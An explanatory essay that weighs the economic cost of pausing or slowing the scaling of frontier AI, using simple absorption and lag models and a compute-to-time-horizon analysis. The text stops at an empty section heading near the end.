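# The economic cost of pausing or slowing the scaling of frontier AI

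## What would be slowed, and what counts as a cost

Frontier models are the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Scaling means increasing training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, from one generation of models to the next. During a pause or slowdown, AI laboratories stop increasing the training compute for their most capable models, or increase it more slowly than before. The economic cost is the gains from continued scaling that the laboratories, their customers and everybody else either miss or get later.

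The proposal goes back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slower progress at the frontier, including at his own laboratory. Both proposals rest on safety. Their cost is a separate question, which depends first on what slows down.

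### How a laboratory uses computing power

A frontier laboratory owns or rents very large numbers of specialised chips and has to decide how to use them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Serving customers is inference, which means running a trained model to answer a question or write code, for example. All three uses draw on the same chips. In a stock-market filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so a laboratory can in principle move a chip from training to serving customers.

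Capability research involves much more than training the model that eventually goes on sale. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a company first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (material that a model or other program produces for training), tests which ideas work, and trains models that it never releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds the evaluation of models and internal inference, which includes the coding and research agents that a laboratory runs for its own work. Because final runs account for less than half of research compute spending, a limit on the largest runs would leave most of a research budget formally unrestricted, although some experiments serve only to prepare a larger run and would have no purpose without it.

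A model is a network of numbers, called weights, that an algorithm adjusts during training to reduce the network's mistakes on examples. Larger training runs have produced better models because, with more compute, developers can use more weights or more examples, and the network learns finer patterns. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5, which did not follow this trend.

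Models would keep improving during a halt to the largest training runs, though probably by less, because bigger runs are no longer the only source of improvement. Bengio and colleagues found that gains since early 2025 had come increasingly from post-training, which refines a model after its initial training, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. More compute in the initial training run still helped too.

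### Pauses, slowdowns, delays and bans

People use the word "pause" for measures with very different economic effects. The table sets out the main ones.

| Measure | Largest training runs | Other capability research | Existing models | Newly finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling pause | Stop growing, or do not start | Continues | Stay on sale | Go on sale |
| Slowdown | Grow more slowly | Continues, perhaps under a cap | Stay on sale | Go on sale, later or with smaller gains |
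| Release delay | Continue | Continues | Stay on sale | Wait |
| Ban on all development | Stop | Stops | Stay on sale, unless the ban covers use | None |

Amodei proposes a slowdown, and writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses the word similarly, to mean deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. One of Parrack's examples is a cap on all research compute, which would limit experiments as well as final training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to go much further. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The first step of that plan is close to the last row of the table.

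Conversely, a measure called a pause can be a slowdown. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), a post on an investment blog, models a two-year international pause starting in 2028. In the model, spending on training falls by 90%, but capability keeps advancing at a fifth of its unregulated speed, so the measure is a severe slowdown.

In a release delay, the laboratory already has the finished model and can use it internally, for instance to help build the next one, while customers wait. Customers lose some months' use of one model, but later models need not arrive late, whereas a scaling pause can delay the whole sequence. The economic dispute is about scaling pauses and slowdowns, with existing models still on sale. A ban on all development would have the highest possible cost, and estimates for a ban are of little use in judging the cost of a year of slower growth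 in training runs.

### Does the next model matter yet?

One side of the dispute holds that a one-year pause would cost almost nothing. Firms and people have to turn a model's abilities into output through products, new workflows and skills, a process known as absorption. Suppose that absorption is the bottleneck, and that existing models can already do far more than anyone asks of them, a gap known as the capability overhang. A better model would then widen the overhang and leave output about where it was, so delaying it for a year would withhold abilities that hardly anyone was going to use. Meanwhile, software firms would keep building products around the older models and their customers would keep learning to use them, so buyers would be readier for the new model when it arrived. The argument requires only that better models be worth little while the pause lasts.

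Some observations favour this view. Bengio and colleagues note that pre-release tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, so a jump in test scores may bring a smaller jump in useful work. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects economic growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep adapting AI to robotics and other uses. Albergotti (2026) also doubts the commercial case for the race, writing in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch".

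The opposing claim is that current revenue and future growth both depend on the next model. Revenue depends on it because open models, which anyone can download and run, follow the frontier closely. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI puts the lag at less than a year for models small enough to run on a personal computer, and infers that a company with a fixed level of capability would struggle to keep a market advantage. On this account, a laboratory that stops improving its models will soon be selling something its customers can run for the price of the electricity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI.

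The growth argument is that a more reliable model needs less checking and less redesign of the work around it, so better models may speed up the slow absorption that supposedly makes them useless. Models also help to build their successors. Amodei writes that this has been the main cause of much faster progress since the summer of 2026, and if he is right, delaying one model delays the later ones too. The Effective Altruism Forum essay goes furthest, comparing stopping AI to halting technology itself, since it would shut off "the source of nearly all growth".

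These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Quick imitation by open models can reduce a laboratory's income, but it also lets users get the capability cheaply from somebody else. Epoch AI also names a second way to stay ahead, offering better integrations with customers' other software, which does not require a larger training run. The argument about growth matters more for society, and it depends on whether better models loosen the limits on their own use.

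Bayesian Investor reduces much of the disagreement to "training dependence", meaning how much of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training runs. The blog's model sets this at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.8, which produces an immediate fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, of 22.2%, 27.8% or 31.2% respectively. The author openly acknowledges that these settings are assumptions, and they are not based on measurements. Even at the lowest setting, the fall is more than a fifth. Share prices reflect expected profits many years ahead, so a pause can lower them sharply even when little of the value available now depends on new training.

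### Whose loss, and for how long

A fall in share prices is a loss to shareholders, which is only part of what society gains or loses. The private cost of slowing is the sales, market position and return on chips already paid for that the slowing laboratory gives up. The social cost is what society as a whole gives up, including users, rival firms and the public, minus the resources the slowdown saves.

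A slowed laboratory's loss can differ greatly from society's. If a customer leaves the laboratory for a rival whose model is just as good, the laboratory loses all of that customer's revenue, but society loses next to nothing. If instead there is no substitute, and a better model would have saved a firm $100 and been sold to it for $10, the laboratory loses at most $10, while society loses $100 less the cost of running the model. Anthropic's legal form reflects this divergence of interests. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

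Coordinating a slowdown can lower the cost to developers while raising the cost to users. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which is a private cost. In his earlier essay, he expects coordinated pacing to spare developers that sacrifice, since their rivals would slow down too. But customers could then no longer switch to a faster competitor, so they may lose more than if only one developer slowed down.

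In Gan's model, slowing capability research can hurt users in two ways. The model has a takeoff period that ends when AI outperforms top experts, after which a laboratory no longer needs this research and can free its research chips to serve users. Slowing the research therefore delays both better models and the release of those chips. The second delay is a large loss if the chips suit inference; otherwise, users lose only the improvement in quality that they have to wait for.

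Losses also differ in how long they last. A loss is temporary if the gap between the slowed world and the unslowed one eventually closes. This requires catch-up, meaning that progress speeds up after a pause and recovers some of the lost time. Even then, the output missed in the meantime is not recovered. A loss is permanent if the gap never closes, or if later progress cannot restore what was lost, as when Amodei's father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived.

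Bayesian Investor's projection contains two permanent losses, one from the pause itself and one from slower growth afterwards. By 2029, the second year of the modelled pause, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI sector is $1.22 trillion, half the $2.43 trillion it would have been without a pause. If revenue then grew as fast as it would have without a pause, it would still be half as large in 2040, at about $100 trillion against $200 trillion. The model instead puts it at $26 trillion, because it assumes that regulation after the pause allows only half the unrestricted rate of progress. The totals are enormous because the model also assumes that, without a pause, economic growth climbs to 30% a year by 2040. Two points carry over to more modest assumptions. About $75 trillion of the $175 trillion gap in 2040 comes from slower growth after the pause has ended, and the model allows for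 no catch-up.

### A frozen frontier

Guthmann (2026), in a forum question of 1 September titled *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, offers a concrete way to compare the two worlds. Guthmann imagines that the weights of Fable and Astra, leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, become public and that frontier training stops there. Teams may still fine-tune the models, adjusting their weights with further training, on perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year. They may also improve the interfaces through which other programs reach the models, and the harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Companies may reorganise and build new workflows, and engineers may get more out of the data centres. Guthmann asks how much lower growth in GDP and in capability would be over one year, five years and n years.

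The cost of a freeze should be measured against the world in which training continued, not against today's economy. The forum commenter who expects growth above 5% a year with AI frozen also considers growth above 10% close to inevitable without a freeze. If the rates were exactly 5% and 10%, the frozen economy would be 4.5% smaller than the other after one year, 21% smaller after five and 37% smaller after ten. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the commenter offers both rates as minimums and derives neither. Still, a freeze could be very costly even if a rich country grew faster during it than at any time in living memory.

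Absorption changes when the gap appears. If it held both economies to 5% growth for the first two years, and the better models raised growth only after that, the gap would be zero after one year and 13% after five. It could then be true both that a delay costs little at first and that later growth depends on the next model.

Public weights in Guthmann's frozen world would push prices down and let anyone build on the models, whereas laboratories would still charge for access during a scaling pause. However, Guthmann's freeze is permanent, which makes it worse for users in that respect. An economy in a one-year pause would roughly follow the frozen path for a year and then leave it. The total cost would depend on the gap between the frozen and unpaused paths at that point and on how quickly the laboratories caught up.

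## When a delay at the frontier costs nothing: three simple models

OpenAI itself has argued that the capability overhang is large. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the company measures how little typical users get out of ChatGPT and urges governments to help them get more. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has written that experience and execution are already closing the gap.

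Whether the overhang makes a pause free depends on what "absorption is the bottleneck" means. It could mean that a better AI model adds nothing until firms have learned to use the current one, that improvements reach users but take years, or that most users are slow to absorb improvements while a few are quick. The three models below illustrate these meanings in turn, using round numbers rather than estimates from data.

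### A strict bottleneck

Let F be the output that frontier models could support if everyone used them fully. Let D be the output that firms' present products, workflows and skills allow them to get from AI, however good the model. Actual output is the smaller of the two. As long as D is below F, raising F does not increase output, so pausing the growth of F has no economic cost.

If D grows at a continuous rate g, it reaches a frozen frontier after ln(F/D)/g years. Suppose F is four times D and D doubles every year. Two doublings close the gap, so a two-year pause doesn't reduce output. In the third year, D would have grown from four to eight times its starting value, but the frozen frontier holds output at four. Output that year is about 31% lower than if the frontier had stayed ahead of D, and 50% lower by the end of the year. A slowdown takes longer to reduce output. If the frontier grows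 by 50% a year instead of stopping, D needs 4.8 years to reach it.

The length of the free period depends heavily on how fast absorption grows, and some measures of use have grown much faster than twofold a year. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If D grew at that pace, a fourfold margin would last a little over five months. Tokens are a poor measure of output, since an agent can use millions of them on a task of little value, and one marketplace may not resemble the whole economy. But anyone who argues for a long free period from the size of the overhang also needs an estimate of how fast users are absorbing it.

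A pause that stays within the free period can still have a cost after it ends. With the same fourfold margin and a frontier that doubles every two years without a pause, D catches up with the frontier after four years. If laboratories pause for the first year and then resume at the old pace, D catches up after three. From the four-year mark on, output is 29% below the unpaused path, because it is now limited by a frontier that is a year late. The pause is permanently free only if D never reaches the delayed frontier, or if the laboratories make up the lost year before it does.

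All this assumes that D does not depend on F. Infante gives a reason to doubt this in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, using a toy example of a firm that translates books. A human translator needs 300 hours for a book of 5,000 sentences and costs $18,000. Checking a machine translation costs $6,000 even if the translation is perfect, and each wrong sentence that reaches print costs $50 in lost business. At 95% accuracy, unchecked output would contain 250 errors and cost $12,500, so the firm keeps its reviewers. At 98%, the errors would cost $5,000, less than the check alone, so the firm can drop the check. At 95%, then, the firm is using the model about as well as it can, though an observer who saw a very capable model in modest use might blame slow management. The next improvement would change the firm's whole way of working.

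The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar objection with Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel argued that firms hire people all the time, even though a new employee is in many ways harder to bring in than an AI that can read all of a company's documents in minutes. If firms still choose the employee, he said, the more likely explanation is that the AI cannot do the job. Amodei replied that diffusion really is slow, because even a coding tool that takes minutes to install has to pass legal, security and budget reviews at a large company, and start-ups adopt it many months earlier. But he also said that models' unreliable use of a computer's screen and programs was "actually blocking deployment". Part of the apparent slack in F is therefore probably a limit in the models, and a pause would preserve that limit.

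### A lag

If better models do help, but slowly, the economic cost of a pause is delayed. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) modeled this delay in two ways to explain why education matters more when technology changes quickly. In the simpler version, firms adopt the best available technology after a fixed number of years. If that lag is five years, a one-year pause has no effect on users for five years, and then they miss a full year of improvement during the sixth. Nelson and Phelps thought a fixed lag was unreasonable because firms should adopt new techniques faster when those techniques are more profitable.

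In their other version, the speed of adoption depends on the size of the gap. A close variant uses logarithms, which count every doubling as an equal step. Let f be the log of frontier capability and a the log of absorbed capability. Then a rises at the rate k(f − a), so users close the gap at a continuous rate k. With k = 0.2 and a steadily advancing frontier, they settle five years behind it. According to Bengio and colleagues, healthcare AI often needs three to five extra years to go from success in research to wide use, so a five-year lag is at the slow end of that range.

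If the frontier stops for one year, its shortfall against the path without a pause grows from nothing to a full year's progress and stays there after training resumes. Only about 9% of that shortfall has reached users by the end of the pause. The remainder then shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.2) a year, so about half the shortfall has reached users three years after the pause, 67% after five years, and eventually all of it. If a year of progress would have doubled frontier capability, absorbed capability is 6% below the no-pause path at the end of the pause, 37% below it five years later, and eventually 50% below it. The resulting loss of output depends on how strongly output responds to capability, which is a separate number.

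An economist who assessed the pause just after it ended would find almost no damage, as in the strict bottleneck model, and could easily conclude that the frontier had not mattered. A large overhang is equally weak evidence for that conclusion. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the steady gap between available technology and technology in use, as a proportion of technology in use, equals the frontier's growth rate divided by the speed of adoption. Rapid progress at the frontier therefore produces a wide gap even though every improvement is eventually adopted.

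The 9% figure depends on measuring the gap in logarithms. Nelson and Phelps originally measured it in levels, which makes the loss arrive much sooner. If the frontier doubles every year and k is still 0.2, users settle at 22% of the frontier's level. About 30% of the shortfall from a one-year pause then reaches users by the time the pause ends, and 99% within five more years. When the frontier is several times above practice, the growth of practice is nearly proportional to the frontier's level, so halving the frontier nearly halves that growth. Economists still use the version in levels. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies it to countries that import AI, with an adoption speed that depends on their capacity to absorb it. The data on AI do not yet show which form is right, and that uncertainty alone could make the early cost of a pause three times higher or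 lower.

There is also some doubt about "in the end all of it". *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) generalised the Nelson–Phelps model to allow for a logistic pattern, in which a country too far behind the leader can grow more slowly and never catch up. Data on countries from 1960 to 1995 supported the logistic pattern. If some firms or countries absorb AI in this way, their own capacity limits their growth, and how advanced the frontier is hardly affects it. A pause would mostly narrow the gap for them, and the strict bottleneck would describe them fairly well.

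If laboratories catch up on a share r of the progress lost in a pause, only the remaining (1 − r) of the frontier's shortfall eventually reaches users. The size of r is an empirical question and depends on what researchers and chips do during the pause. If r is one half and the frontier doubles every year, the lasting loss of capability from a one-year pause is 29%, compared with 50% if there is no catch-up.

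In the lag model, a pause still has a cost even if the frontier catches up completely. Suppose the frontier loses a year's progress during the pause and recovers it steadily over the following year. The users' shortfall peaks at only 17% of the frontier's largest shortfall, but it fades slowly. Added up over time, it exactly equals the frontier's shortfall, and 82% of it falls after the frontier has fully recovered. The lag spreads out and delays the loss, which reduces its cost only because future losses count for less than present ones.

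### A few quick users and many slow ones

Both models so far treat the economy as one user. Suppose instead that a few firms absorb a new AI model immediately while the rest follow with k = 0.2. The average firm would have plenty of slack, but the pause would hurt the quick firms from the first day.

How much this matters depends on how much of the value lies with the quick firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that among its business customers, the top tenth of firms, ranked each month by output tokens per active user, produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. In a group of ten equal-sized firms, with one leader and nine typical firms, the leader would account for 22% of all use at January's ratio and 48% at June's. If the leader absorbs new models at once, the firms together would have felt 53% of the frontier's shortfall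 by the end of a one-year pause, weighted by June's pattern of use, or 30% weighted by January's. The nine typical firms would have felt only 9% of it, so a survey that counted every firm equally would show little harm from the pause.

Spending on AI is even more lopsided. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI, while many smaller ones were only beginning. In the survey's supplement, the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm expects to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, while the average is $8.3 million, 237 times as much. Differences in firm size explain only part of this gap, since average revenue is 76 times the median. We can therefore learn very little about most AI spending from the median firm's experience.

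However, a firm that uses its present model heavily may still have more it could do with it. OpenAI stresses that its leading firms have the same models as the others, so their lead comes from how they use them. In January, OpenAI found that a power user, at the 95th percentile of people on its $20 plan, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, while its own average employee used fifteen times as many. And 95% of OpenAI's staff use plugins (add-ons that connect the model to a company's data and tools) every week, against 21% of active users at the leading firms. If the way OpenAI's staff use models is worth imitating, even the leading firms could do much more with existing ones. A pause may immediately hurt only a small group of users, made up of the laboratories, which use models to build their successors, and firms with tasks that today's models narrowly fail.

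The table compares how much of the frontier's shortfall reaches users after a one-year pause, under the different assumptions and without catch-up.

| Assumption about absorption | End of the pause | Five years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck, frontier always ahead of D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict bottleneck, fourfold margin, D doubling yearly, frontier every two years | 0% | 100% | 100% |
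| Fixed lag of five years | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap closing in logs, k = 0.2 | 9% | 67% | 100% |
| Gap closing in levels, k = 0.2, frontier doubling yearly | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| One leader with 48% of use, the rest with k = 0.2 in logs | 53% | 83% | 100% |

"Absorption is the bottleneck" could describe any of these rows. Only the top row implies that a delay costs nothing, and it requires the frontier to stay ahead of users indefinitely, even after a one-year delay.

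### When the pause changes the speed of absorption

So far, k has stayed the same during the pause. In practice, a pause could raise or lower k, and a small change would matter. Suppose, in the logarithmic version, that users are five years behind a steadily advancing frontier when the pause begins. If k rose from 0.20 to just over 0.22 during the pause, they would end the year where they would have been without it. If k rose to 0.25, they would end it slightly ahead. If k fell to 0.15, about 30% of the frontier's shortfall would have reached them by the end of the year, compared with 9% if k had stayed at 0.20.

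A temporary rise in k only delays the loss, though. Once k returns to 0.2, users gradually fall back to five years behind a frontier that is itself a year late, and the loss reaches its full size. To cancel it permanently, k has to stay at 0.25, which would put users four years behind instead of five. The pause would have to produce lasting improvements, such as better tools for connecting models to company systems or managers who have learned to reorganise work around AI.

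A delay could speed up absorption because engineers who would have trained the next model could build products around the current one, and because firms could stop waiting for better models. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait and decide later. Full deployment has a cost that the firm cannot recover, and the installed system captures only a fraction of later progress at the frontier unless the firm pays again. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying if that fraction is low and later adoption is likely to be worthwhile. With Tewari's illustrative values, if the system captures 20% of later progress, faster expected progress has this effect whenever the chance that later adoption will be worthwhile exceeds 25%. If the system captures 80%, it never does. The motive to wait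 is strongest for firms that would have to rebuild their processes around one particular model, and weak for firms that rent access to a chatbot and get each new version automatically.

A pause reverses the argument only if the present model is good enough to justify the cost of deploying it. In Tewari's baseline, deploying with no further progress loses money, so the firm does best to do nothing. The present model is good enough in a variant where deployment costs 1.5 instead of 2, installed systems capture 20% of later progress, and the firm knows what is coming. If the frontier is going to rise from 1 to 2.4, a pilot is worth 1.19 to the firm and immediate deployment is worth 0.52, so the firm runs a pilot. If the frontier stays at 1, immediate deployment is worth 0.25 and a pilot loses money, so the firm deploys at once. The pause speeds up adoption but leaves the firm with 0.25 instead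 of 1.19. A rush of deployments during a pause would therefore not prove that the pause's benefits exceeded its costs.

The terms of a pause also affect whether firms wait to deploy AI. In Tewari's model, greater uncertainty about the future frontier raises the value of waiting and of pilots but leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged. A pause that might end at any moment could therefore keep firms waiting. So could a pause with a fixed end date, if firms expected a much better model soon after it. A pause should reduce waiting most when firms expect current models to remain the best available for long enough to repay the cost of installing them.

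Absorption could also slow if new models are what gets people to try AI again. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting weak product-market fit, meaning that many people have found no daily need for the product. He thinks OpenAI moved into advertising partly to give non-paying users the latest models, in the hope that they will use them more. In an account of its business customers, OpenAI reports that weekly users of its agent Codex grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales between February and the summer of 2026, against fivefold in engineering. The company attributes the spread beyond software partly to continued scaling and advances in training, which brought more kinds of work within reach. Growth from a very small base produces large multiples, and new features arrived in the same months, so the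 figures do not isolate what the models contributed.

A better model can raise k more directly by doing some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software, preparing data, or drafting the tests that a security department asks for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a take-off model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of mental work speeds up later adoption. In that case, a pause would slow both the frontier and users' approach to it. The same work also sets out the opposing position, that regulatory approval, liability and organisational change will delay adoption whatever the models can do. On that view, k hardly depends on the frontier, and a pause would give institutions a year to catch up.

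*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested something close to the novelty effect inside a single company. It compared the output of developers who used AI with that of developers who did not, before and after the releases of three Anthropic models between autumn 2025 and early 2026. AI users gained slightly more than non-users after the first release, about the same after the second and somewhat less after the third, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that each release gives users a new boost. But by the end only 36 developers had spent even a month without AI, too few for a precise comparison, and the company had ordered everyone to double their output, so staff had a strong reason to use AI with or without a new model. A simpler test, which did not separate releases from the general rise in AI use at the company,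 was misleading because a fictitious release in August 2025 appeared to have an effect as large as the real ones.

### What would have to be measured

The margin F/D matters most in the strict bottleneck, and researchers would need to measure it in output. OpenAI's overhang statistics compare heavy users with typical users and, as OpenAI acknowledges, do not measure what the models could do at their best. Researchers could get a better estimate by taking firms that already have a model, helping some of them use it, and measuring how much more those firms produce. They could then use the growth rate of D to estimate how long the margin would last.

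To model the lag, we still need an estimate of k for each industry and evidence on whether the gap closes in levels, in logs or after a fixed delay. Few researchers have tried to estimate anything of the kind, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a limited number of quantitative models of how AI spreads. Sales and usage records could help if they showed how long customers keep using an old model after a better one appears, and what new uses they find for the better one.

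Researchers could also use those records to measure how much of AI's value comes from users who switch at once, which determines how much a pause costs in its first year. They should weight users by money or output, because counting firms understates the importance of heavy users and counting tokens may overstate it. To estimate how much output is lost when capability is lost, they would also need to know how strongly output responds to absorbed capability. Output may rise steeply just below the point where a firm can stop checking the work, and barely respond elsewhere.

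Without a pause, nobody can directly observe the share r of lost progress that laboratories recover afterwards, or how much k changes and how much of that change lasts. The closest substitute would be an unexpected delay to a single model. If customers who had been waiting for the delayed model began deploying the older one faster, and otherwise similar customers did not, that would show that waiting had been slowing absorption.

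## What slower growth in training compute takes away, and what keeps improving

Customers buy capability, so what they lose when training compute grows more slowly depends on how closely capability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out this relationship for one measure of capability, the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years.

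### From compute to time horizon

Let C be the compute used to train a model and A the quality of its algorithms, where doubling A means that the same compute achieves what used to take twice as much. The time horizon then depends on the product A × C. If a 1% rise in that product lengthens the horizon by s%,

growth of horizon = s × (growth of C + growth of A).

These growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that doubles each year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples.

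Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute of their own, E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when it grows more slowly, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At recent rates of compute growth, this takes months.

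Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth of horizon = s × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E).

If laboratories keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, C and E both grow at the rate of total research compute, and the horizon grows at s(1 + λ/β) times that rate. Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, this multiplier must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if research compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

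A scaling pause stops growth in training compute (C), while E can keep growing. If λ/β is 0.95, the estimate Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, training compute accounts for 1/1.95 of the horizon's growth, or just over half. Freezing the size of the largest runs would therefore slow the horizon's growth about as much as halving the growth of all research compute. Yet those runs may use only a tenth of research compute, the share Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks.

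If experimental compute also stopped growing, algorithms would still improve for a while, but each improvement would take longer to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic quality has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. With β set to 1 for illustration, quality would rise 2.3-fold in the first year of a freeze and 1.6-fold in the second. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow over one year in each case, using their estimate of 0.454 for s. The second row applies once algorithmic progress has settled at its lower rate.

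| During the year | Growth of the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All research compute grows as before | 3.3-fold |
| All research compute grows half as fast | 1.8-fold |
| Largest training runs stop growing, experiments grow as before | 1.8-fold |
| All research compute stops growing | 1.4-fold |

### The test and the forecast

The derivation holds only if s stays constant as compute grows. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues looked for models that shared algorithms but differed in training compute, and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that come in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. If s is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the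 same slope.

The lines are nearly straight and parallel. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explains 90.6% of the variation that remains after each combination of model family and benchmark gets its own starting level. The lines flatten somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between sizes, and so did the efficiency of training. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced actual compute with the amount that an efficiently trained model would have needed, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%. At their estimate of s, ten times as much training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold.

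The paper does not treat this result as decisive, since it comes from two model families and some flattening remains. The comparison also tests only half of the theory. Comparing models with identical algorithms cannot show how fast algorithms would improve if researchers had less compute for experiments, and the effect of that compute on algorithmic progress accounts for nearly half of the horizon's growth in the model.

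Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported it in 2025, to make their forecast. OpenAI's compute would grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

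The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach any given horizon later at that level, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halves at some date, each doubling of the horizon after that date takes 14 months instead of seven. A milestone two doublings away is 14 months late, and one six doublings away is three and a half years late. A permanent slowdown therefore has little effect on tasks that AI can almost do already and a large effect on distant ones. The flattening would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed s to decline as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

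### When AI does the research

The main model leaves out researchers and treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. By assumption, this rules out a self-sustaining cycle in which AI improves AI on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, with a weight of 0.67 against 0.33 for experimental compute. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

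Since then, AI has taken over some of the research labour, and Amodei attributes the recent acceleration chiefly to this change. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. The equation with labour can include this effect if we count the work of AI as labour and assume that a 1% longer horizon adds 1% to the total. With the values above, a 1% rise in research labour eventually lengthens the horizon by 0.29%. The longer horizon then adds more labour, which lengthens the horizon again. With this feedback, the horizon would grow 41% faster, and a doubling time of seven months would fall to five.

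Halving the growth of compute still cuts the horizon's growth by 45%, because the feedback from AI research multiplies the contributions of compute and human staff equally. After a year at the lower rate, the laboratory is about 5.4 months behind its unslowed path, with or without AI researchers. But AI researchers speed up progress, so the same delay means losing 1.1 doublings of the horizon, compared with 0.8 without them.

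The result changes if AI labour grows for reasons unrelated to new frontier models, such as cheaper inference or better tools for agents. If effective labour tripled every year regardless, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by less than 40%. If a 1% longer horizon added more than about 3.5% to research labour, each round of the feedback would be larger than the one before. Software progress would then sustain itself without growth in compute, and the proportional rule would no longer hold.

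All of this assumes that more labour always helps, even when the number of experiments is limited. If AI researchers mostly wait for chips, adding more researchers achieves little, and the main model's 50% is closer to the truth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of capability, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. One would expect this if AI were speeding up research, but a laboratory that gave a larger share of its chips to training could produce the same pattern, so recent data do not settle the matter.

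### A slowdown that may come anyway

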